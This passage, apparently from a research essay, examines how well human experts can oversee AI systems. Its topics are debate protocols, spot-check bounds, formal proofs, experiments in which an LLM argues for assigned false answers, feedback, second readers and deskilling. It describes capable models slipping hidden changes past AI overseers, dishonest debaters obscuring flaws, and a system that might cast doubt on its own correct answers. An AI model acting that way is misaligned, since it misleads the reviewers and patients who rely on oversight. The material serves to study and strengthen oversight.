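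These estimates extend lines fitted to models that are now old, and all the overseers were AIs. The games also differ from expert review. In the coding game, for example, more capable models did better mainly because more of their hidden changes worked, not because the changes were harder to spot.

The distinction between general ability and skill at a game suggests how domain expertise could help. A specialist may be far less capable than an AI overall but much closer to it at judging, say, kidney scans. If training halves a 400-point gap in the relevant skill, the overseer's chance of winning rises from 9 to 24 percent according to the formula, which is a large improvement, though the overseer still usually loses.

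### Splitting an argument into smaller checks

One response to these problems is to have the expert judge small pieces of an argument instead of the whole, under rules that make it hard for the AI to hide a flaw between the pieces.

*Prover–estimator debate* is an attempt to deal with obfuscated arguments in this way. According to AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, earlier forms of debate that split a problem into parts let a dishonest debater, with little computation, force an honest opponent to solve an intractable problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a method in which the opponent doesn't have to identify the false part. One AI, the prover, breaks a problem into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true, and the prover can challenge an estimate as wrong.

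In the RSA-2048 example, the estimator can't identify which of the two claims is false, so it might give each a 50 percent chance of being true. The prover can't show that either estimate is too low without locating the factor. The argument that RSA-2048 is prime then fails, although nobody has found the false claim. Similarly, if one of 1,000 steps is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator can give each a 99.9 percent chance. That adds up to one expected error, which is enough to reject an argument that needs every step.

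The result is mathematical and covers which false arguments AIs with limited computing power can get accepted. It is weakest when a true conclusion depends on a long chain of steps, because a sound argument may then fail along with the false ones unless the prover can show that the estimator's small doubts are unjustified. People would also still have to judge the smallest claims correctly.

Zhang and colleagues explicitly allow for human mistakes. In their main example, an AI claims to have written a conference schedule with no conflicts. An organiser lists every requirement, such as keeping a speaker's two sessions from overlapping, then picks one at random and checks it against the original records. The organiser rejects the schedule if any check fails and accepts it once enough checks pass.

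Their method puts limits on two kinds of error, accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one. Let *q* be the largest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, *c* the smallest chance that the person performs a check correctly, and *a* the smallest chance that an honest AI supplies what the check needs. If these values stay the same for *n* checks, then:

chance of accepting a false claim ≤ (1 − *c*(1 − *q*))^*n*

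chance of accepting a true claim ≥ (*ac*)^*n*

More checks make the organiser less likely to accept a false claim, but they also create more chances to reject a true one. The limit on the chance of accepting a false claim holds however cleverly the AI argues, because whether a claim passes depends on the records, not on the AI's explanation.

The table applies these formulas to a schedule with 100 requirements, an honest AI that always supplies the right records when the schedule is sound, and at most a 5 percent chance of accepting a bad schedule.

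| Requirements a bad schedule breaks | Checks performed correctly | Checks needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 332 | Almost 0 |
| 1 | 99% | 302 | 5% |
| 20 | 90% | 16 | 19% |
| 20 | 99% | 14 | 87% |

Random checks work well when a false claim breaks many requirements and the person rarely makes mistakes. With a single conflict, the organiser needs more than 300 random checks, so going through the whole list two or three times would be quicker. The guarantees in the last column are worst cases, and a real organiser would probably do better.

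Splitting a review can help most when a complete check is too much for one person. Zhang and colleagues compare multiplying two large tables of numbers in full with running five quick random tests of the product. Under their assumptions about human error, a person doing the full calculation has up to a 6.2 percent chance of accepting a wrong product, compared with 3.3 percent for the five tests. In their model, more expertise makes the full check easier and can remove the tests' advantage. Lay people and less experienced reviewers might therefore benefit more from small checks than specialists do.

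The researchers have not tested the method on people. They cite 2020 experiments by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable. Unlike a conference schedule, most arguments don't have a complete list of requirements or records to compare them with.

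### When a computer checks the proof

Mathematics has a stronger solution. A mathematician or an AI can write a proof in a proof language such as Lean, precisely enough for a computer to check every step against fixed rules. Neither fatigue nor fluent writing affects the check. Lean rejects any proof with a gap, even if no person could have found it.

This has allowed mathematicians to accept results that few of them could check by reading. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and helped solve long-standing open problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88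 hours. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that in December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem about the shape of space, and proved the main result in Lean.

Experts still have to check that the theorem means what people think it means. Suppose someone defines a "smooth flow" in Lean so strictly that no flow qualifies. Any statement about all smooth flows is then true, and Lean will accept a proof of it, even though the theorem doesn't describe any flow. Zhang and colleagues make the general point that checking a formal statement doesn't show that it matches the original claim.

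The Navier–Stokes results show why a theorem's exact wording matters. OpenAI proved that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that this can also happen with no outside force, as Terence Tao (2026) describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. A computer can check both proofs, but only someone who knows the subject can explain how the theorems differ and which one answers a given question. Reading a theorem's statement and definitions is usually much less work than checking its proof, so machine checking makes the expert's job more manageable.

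A checked proof doesn't necessarily help the expert understand why the theorem is true. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, accepted that AI can now solve major problems but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Their statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026), says the race to solve famous problems as a benchmark harms the field. For the narrower purpose of rejecting false arguments, a checked proof works even if the expert doesn't understand it. But mathematicians who don't understand a proof may be less able to judge the next claim that comes without one, such as an AI's advice about which problems are worth pursuing.

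### Medicine, policy and strategy

Most arguments that doctors and officials have to judge can't be written as Lean proofs. Suppose an AI argues that a hospital should stop giving a certain blood thinner after hip surgery. A computer can repeat the calculations and confirm that the cited trials exist, but a surgeon has to judge whether the patients in those trials resemble the hospital's own, who may be older and have weaker kidneys. Someone also has to decide how many extra blood clots are acceptable to prevent one serious bleed, which a proof can't settle.

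Policy arguments are even harder to check, because a government can't run the same city twice, once with rent control and once without. In military or business strategy, opponents also react to what they see, and a leader may face a particular decision only once. An AI could correctly calculate what follows from its assumptions when the whole disagreement is about those assumptions.

AI may also have less of an advantage over experts in such work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, experts keep more of their lead in fields where answers are hard to verify, which is where they most need it. However, an AI that is only moderately good at policy can still be very good at arguing about it. It is also harder to tell how large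 the experts' remaining lead is when the answers can't be verified.

Reviewers can still prefer arguments that don't depend on every step. Barnes and Christiano suggest trusting an argument when it is small enough for a reviewer to find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws would make it wrong. Suppose a recommendation depends on a chain of 20 steps, each with an unrelated 98 percent chance of being true. The chance that the whole chain is sound is about 67 percent. If three such chains support the same recommendation and their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one is sound is about 96 percent.

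Those errors may be related if the same AI supplied all three chains. It could have based all three on the same mistaken estimate of how many patients bleed after surgery, or left out the evidence against each. An expert who doesn't understand every step can still look for such overlap and get one of the estimates from another source.

A reviewer could also refuse to approve any argument that is too long or difficult to check. The method proposed by Zhang and colleagues does this by rejecting a claim if the reviewer runs out of time before enough checks have passed. They stress that such a rejection doesn't mean the claim is false. The rule is a form of indiscriminate resistance if it is applied to every difficult argument. It makes sense when an AI argues for switching off a safety system that the hospital can leave running while it investigates. If the AI argues that a common drug is killing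 patients, waiting may be more dangerous than acting.

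## Conditions that make expert review more reliable

To discourage doctors from approving every fluent AI argument or rejecting every difficult one, a hospital can tell them when the AI was wrong, warn them about errors, have them write down their own view before seeing the AI's argument, add a second reader, or keep them practising without AI. Researchers have tested some of these conditions on professionals and others only on lay people.

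### Learning whether the AI was right

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested feedback in four experiments. The first three used American psychology students and the fourth used online participants. Everyone first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was about when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its day-10 size. The correct answer is day 9, but day 5 is tempting.

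Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor for up to five minutes each. The advisor was usually an LLM instructed to argue for an assigned answer, true or false. It built a track record on the first four questions, and on the fifth it always argued against the participant's original answer.

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation with an LLM. The fifth question was one they had been very unsure about. When the LLM had been right on all four earlier questions, 95 percent of students changed their answer to the fifth. The share was 80 percent when it had been right on two and 61 percent when it had been wrong on all four. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40 percent would have switched by chance, because the students were so unsure.

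The second experiment repeated this with 128 students who received no feedback. This time the LLM's record made no difference, and the LLM changed 90, 88 and 89 percent of answers respectively.

The third experiment was a harder test for the LLM. The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 percent on average), and the LLM always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and to have a conversation or see only a one-line hint naming the LLM's answer. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer.

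| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, LLM right on all four earlier questions | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation, LLM wrong on all four | 21% | 48% |
| Hint, LLM right on all four | 25% | 19% |
| Hint, LLM wrong on all four | 6% | 16% |

With feedback, students trusted the reliable LLM much more than the unreliable one. Without feedback, they trusted the LLM that had been wrong every time at least as much as the one that had been right, though the 10-point difference could be due to chance.

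Feedback also made some students easier to mislead. When the LLM had a perfect record, 67 percent of students who had received feedback confirming that record gave up a correct answer, compared with 38 percent of those who had not. Feedback seems to have mainly changed how much students trusted the LLM in general (their response bias, in signal detection terms), rather than their ability to recognise a false argument. This is useful when an AI is usually wrong, but when it is usually right, professionals may learn from feedback to accept its rare errors.

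In the fourth experiment, 263 people received feedback while taking advice from either GPT-5 or another participant. On the fifth question, GPT-5 changed 90 percent of participants' answers if its record was perfect and 55 percent if it had been right half the time. For human advisors, the figures were 51 and 45 percent, with no detectable difference between them. On the first question, before it had any record, GPT-5 changed 83 percent of the answers it argued against. Participants therefore had high trust in GPT-5 from the start and trusted it less when they learned of its errors.

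This experiment also compared true and false arguments on the fifth question. GPT-5 persuaded people 78 percent of the time when its answer was true and 63 percent when it was false, which gives a d′ of about 0.4. When people argued with each other, the rates were 65 and 33 percent, which gives a d′ of about 0.8. The difference between the two d′ values could be due to chance, but neither suggests that feedback had made people highly selective.

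### Self-rated expertise and noticing errors

Jones and colleagues also asked participants to rate their own expertise in physics, logic and probability. People who rated themselves higher in a field were more accurate and more confident on its questions. But they were no better at resisting persuasion, in any single field or across all three.

This is weak evidence about domain expertise. Only 3 percent of the ratings were "advanced", and participants gave their ratings after the conversations, when some had just learned that they had got several questions wrong. A physicist might have done far better on the physics questions than a student who had enjoyed physics at school.

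People were less likely to abandon a correct answer when they were confident in it. Pooling the experiments, the researchers estimated that an LLM would change 82 percent of correct answers held with 50 percent confidence, but 60 percent of those held with 90 percent confidence. Confidence made much less difference when people started with a wrong answer. Experts might benefit from this pattern because they should be confident in more correct answers. But the participants were poor judges of when to be confident, since 45 percent of the answers they gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong.

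Some people noticed false arguments without becoming more suspicious of the LLM. In the third experiment, students without feedback changed their answers in 81 percent of early disagreements when the LLM argued for the correct answer and in 48 percent when it argued for a wrong one. But those who had faced four false arguments trusted the LLM just as much on the fifth question. They may have been confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the LLM was unreliable. Experts who reject an AI's answer could therefore benefit from recording the disagreement and checking later which answer was right.

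The experiments lasted one session and offered no payment for accuracy, so professionals with more at stake might learn faster. But they would usually face a much less obvious pattern than four errors in a row.

### Which professions get feedback

Jones and colleagues gave people an immediate and authoritative answer, which few jobs provide.

| Work | What can reveal an AI's error | Usual delay | What it can miss |
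|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Running the code | Seconds | Flaws that no test covers |
| Reading scans | Surgery, a biopsy or a later scan | Days to months | Disease in patients nobody examines again |
| Litigation | The opposing lawyers or the judge | Weeks to months | Errors that neither side checks |
| Prescribing | The patient's progress | Days to years | Patients who would have recovered anyway |
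| Policy and intelligence | Later events | Years, if ever | Effects with many other causes |

Programming comes closest to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions for learning from experience, at least for errors that appear when the program runs. Policy and intelligence work is often furthest from meeting those conditions.

Seeing outcomes quickly is not enough if they reveal little about whether the advice was right. Vinas and colleagues showed doctors immediately whether each patient had recovered, but a single recovery could occur whether the label was true or false. Jones and colleagues, by contrast, told their student participants directly whether the answer was right. The students' results do not show that doctors would learn equally well from ordinary practice.

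An organisation can create better feedback by checking a random sample of the AI's answers against an independent source and showing reviewers the results. The sample has to be large when errors are rare. If a share *e* of answers is wrong, then:

chance that *n* checked answers include at least one error = 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

A reviewer needs only 5 checked answers to have a 95 percent chance of seeing an error if the AI is wrong half the time, but 29 if it is wrong 10 percent of the time and 149 if it is wrong 2 percent of the time. A reviewer also learns little from one error about which kinds of answer to distrust. The organisation could help reviewers learn faster by including cases in which it already knows the AI is wrong, but they would then need to know that errors are rarer in their real work.

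### Warnings and confidence signals

General warnings are easy to give, but there is little evidence that they are enough. Before the conversations, Jones and colleagues told students that the advisor might not always be correct and to think critically. In the second experiment, the LLM still changed almost nine in ten answers, whether they were true or false. The researchers had no group without the warning, so it may have helped a little. BCG's consultants were also warned that GPT-4 could be wrong, and many still followed its wrong recommendation.

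Effective warnings can overcorrect, because measures against automation bias may lead people to discount AI output too much (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). A company worried about being blamed for overreliance might even design its system to cast doubt on its own correct answers. This would harm the organisation using the system and the people it makes decisions about, such as a patient whose doctor dismisses a correct diagnosis.

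To make reviewers more selective, a warning has to appear on a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and marks 70 percent of the right ones and 30 percent of the wrong ones as high confidence. If reviewers treat a missing mark as a warning, the warning covers 70 of the 100 wrong answers (70 percent) and 270 of the 900 right ones (30 percent).

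| Mark | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 630 | 30 | 4.5% |
| Low confidence | 270 | 70 | 20.6% |

Suppose 100 of an AI's 1,000 answers are wrong, and 70 of those errors are among its 340 low-confidence answers. An expert with time to check 340 answers could catch up to 70 errors by checking the low-confidence ones, but only about 34 by checking at random. However, an expert who skips the high-confidence answers will miss the other 30 errors, which may have the most convincing arguments.

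People can sometimes learn which advice to trust without feedback, using signals in the advice itself. Jones and colleagues describe a 2000 study by Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger in which people estimated when historical events had happened. Each piece of advice was a date with a range around it. People learned to trust better advice more, perhaps because a wide range could show that an adviser was unsure and an absurd date could show that the adviser knew little. An LLM that defends one of two answers in fluent prose may give neither clue.

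The most relevant evidence from professionals comes from the endoscopy study, where steady highlighting accompanied good corrections more often than bad ones. The study did not test whether teaching endoscopists to use that clue would improve their decisions.

### Recording a judgement first

A doctor who records a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output can compare the two and notice disagreements they might otherwise miss. When Xu and colleagues tested physicians, those who saw the AI's answer first deferred to it more, although the groups were small.

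Recording an answer first does not stop people from giving it up. All of Jones and colleagues' participants recorded an answer and a confidence rating before meeting the advisor. In the third experiment, 38 to 48 percent of those who had a conversation without feedback abandoned a correct answer they had been almost certain of. The physicians who used CORA also answered first, and gave up about a third of the correct answers that it contradicted.

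Writing down the reasons as well might help more. A radiologist could record "no fracture, because the line continues beyond the bone", then check whether the AI's argument explains the line. If the AI writes three paragraphs about how often doctors miss fractures, the radiologist can see that it hasn't addressed the line. The timing probably matters. Jones and colleagues asked people to explain their answers after the conversation, when they could repeat the LLM's argument.

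The procedure can also make experts stick to mistakes. The experts in the endoscopy study also answered first, and they rejected most of the AI's valid corrections. When the AI disagrees with an expert's written first answer, the expert should therefore look more closely at the evidence rather than keep the answer because it is already written down.

Forming a judgement before reading the AI's argument takes time. A lawyer who fully researches a question before reading the AI's memo saves little of the time the AI was meant to save. An organisation could reserve this procedure for decisions that would be hard to reverse, or use it on a random sample of cases to measure how often the AI leads reviewers to change correct judgements.

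### Adding a second reader

A second reader can catch an error that the first one missed. How much this helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. If each accepts a piece of advice with probability *p*, and their decisions have a correlation of *r*, then:

chance that both accept it = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

The table applies this to reviewers A and B from the first section, with a rule that both readers must accept the advice.

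| Readers | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One like A | 90% | 30% | 1.8 |
| Two like A, unrelated decisions | 81% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Two like A, correlation of 0.5 | 86% | 20% | 1.9 |
| One like B | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Two like B, unrelated decisions | 9% | 9% | 0 |

Requiring two reviewers to accept AI advice makes review more selective if each is more likely to accept right advice than wrong advice. Much of that gain disappears when the reviewers tend to agree for reasons other than the truth, and if neither can distinguish right advice from wrong, the rule only increases rejections. Because the rule also blocks some right advice, it suits decisions in which a false approval does much more harm than a delay.

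Two experts who read the same persuasive argument are likely to make similar mistakes. The second expert's judgment is more independent if they examine the case before seeing the AI's argument or the first expert's verdict. Showing them only the finished document would be worse, because good writing can hide a wrong recommendation, as it did in the BCG experiment.

Panels of lay debate judges did better by voting than the average judge did alone. Voting may help specialists less, because people with the same training may make the same mistakes when they review the same argument. A surgeon and a pharmacist reviewing the same recommendation might share fewer mistakes than two surgeons would, but each would also be judging some matters outside their own field.

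### Keeping the skill

Experts can contradict an AI only while they can still do the work themselves. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues raised the possibility that routine AI use erodes that ability. It examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres, where doctors had begun using an AI that flags possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years of experience.

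The researchers looked only at colonoscopies performed without the AI. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of 648 procedures, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) gives reasons why the fall may not be due to lost skill. The study was observational, and the patients differed before and after, with women making up 62 percent of the first group and 55 percent of the second. The researchers adjusted for several differences but may have missed others. They did not report how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. It is also unclear whether all the later patients were randomly assigned to a procedure without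 AI. Sánchez adds that seasonal changes could have contributed.

The number of advanced adenomas per procedure hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). If doctors were missing more growths, they may have missed mainly the less serious ones, but advanced adenomas were too rare in the study to be sure.

A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, is more reassuring. Seven inexperienced and six experienced endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies. The AI raised the inexperienced group's polyp detection rate from 31.9 to 39.5 percent. After they stopped using it, their rate was 36.3 percent, not significantly different from the start. The experienced group's rate did not change significantly. An editorial on work by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also calls the findings a reassuring signal.

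These results don't show whether AI use makes experts worse at rejecting wrong advice, because both studies measured how much doctors found without any advice. It could plausibly do so by reducing their attention. Zhou cites a study in which endoscopists' eyes moved less across the screen when an AI was marking polyps. Someone who searches less may miss what the AI fails to mark, even if their skill is intact.

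People may also never learn the skills they need to check AI output. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a randomized trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers completed a basic coding task with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant scored 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, a skill that reviewers of AI code need. The trial measured learning from one task, not the loss of an established skill.

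Regular work without AI is an obvious precaution, but none of these studies tested how much of it experts need. The Polish doctors had continued to perform some colonoscopies without AI, and their detection rate still fell. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the study, says in the article republished by Scientific American that there is no established solution to the loss of skill.

### What the EU AI Act requires

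The EU AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, including some used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The European Commission's *Article 14* says companies that provide these systems must enable overseers to understand the systems' limits, interpret their output and override it. Providers must also help overseers stay alert to automation bias, which the Act describes as the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output.

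The European Commission's *Article 26* separately requires organisations that use the systems, which the Act calls deployers, to choose overseers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article doesn't specify how much competence is necessary, or whether competence means knowledge of AI, domain expertise or both.

Neither article applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments made in July 2026. The same amendments weakened a duty that already applies to AI providers and deployers generally, who must now take measures to support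 their staff's knowledge of AI instead of ensuring a sufficient level of it.

| Condition | Whom researchers tested | Required by Articles 14 and 26? |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on the AI's accuracy | Mainly lay people | No, but deployers must monitor the system and normally keep logs for at least six months |
| Awareness of overreliance | Lay people and consultants | Yes |
| Recording a judgement first | Lay people and physicians | No |
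| A second reviewer | Lay panels of debate judges | Only for remote biometric identification, with exceptions |
| Practice without AI | No direct test | No |

The rule on biometric identification is the most specific. Before an organisation acts on a match from a system that identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must verify it separately. This requires some of the independence that makes a second reader useful. But EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate.

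Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act should not place the duty to raise awareness on the provider alone. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the deployer decides how many cases a reviewer must handle in a given time, and workload and tiredness can both contribute to automation bias. They therefore read the deployer's duty to provide competent and supported overseers as covering the causes of bias that the deployer controls. They also think a notice about automation bias should not satisfy the provider's duty, since Article 14 requires effective oversight.

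Proving that oversight was ineffective would be difficult. A single wrong decision can't establish automation bias, because the reviewer might have made the same mistake without the AI. Sometimes there is no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider treats a group's selection rate as fair if it is at least 80 percent of the rate of the group selected most often. If the system selects 30 percent of women and 40 percent of men, it fails that test, because the women's rate is only 75 percent of the men's. But EU discrimination law relies more on context than on a fixed threshold, so a reviewer who lets the selection stand may have deferred to the AI or may have had good reasons to think it fair.
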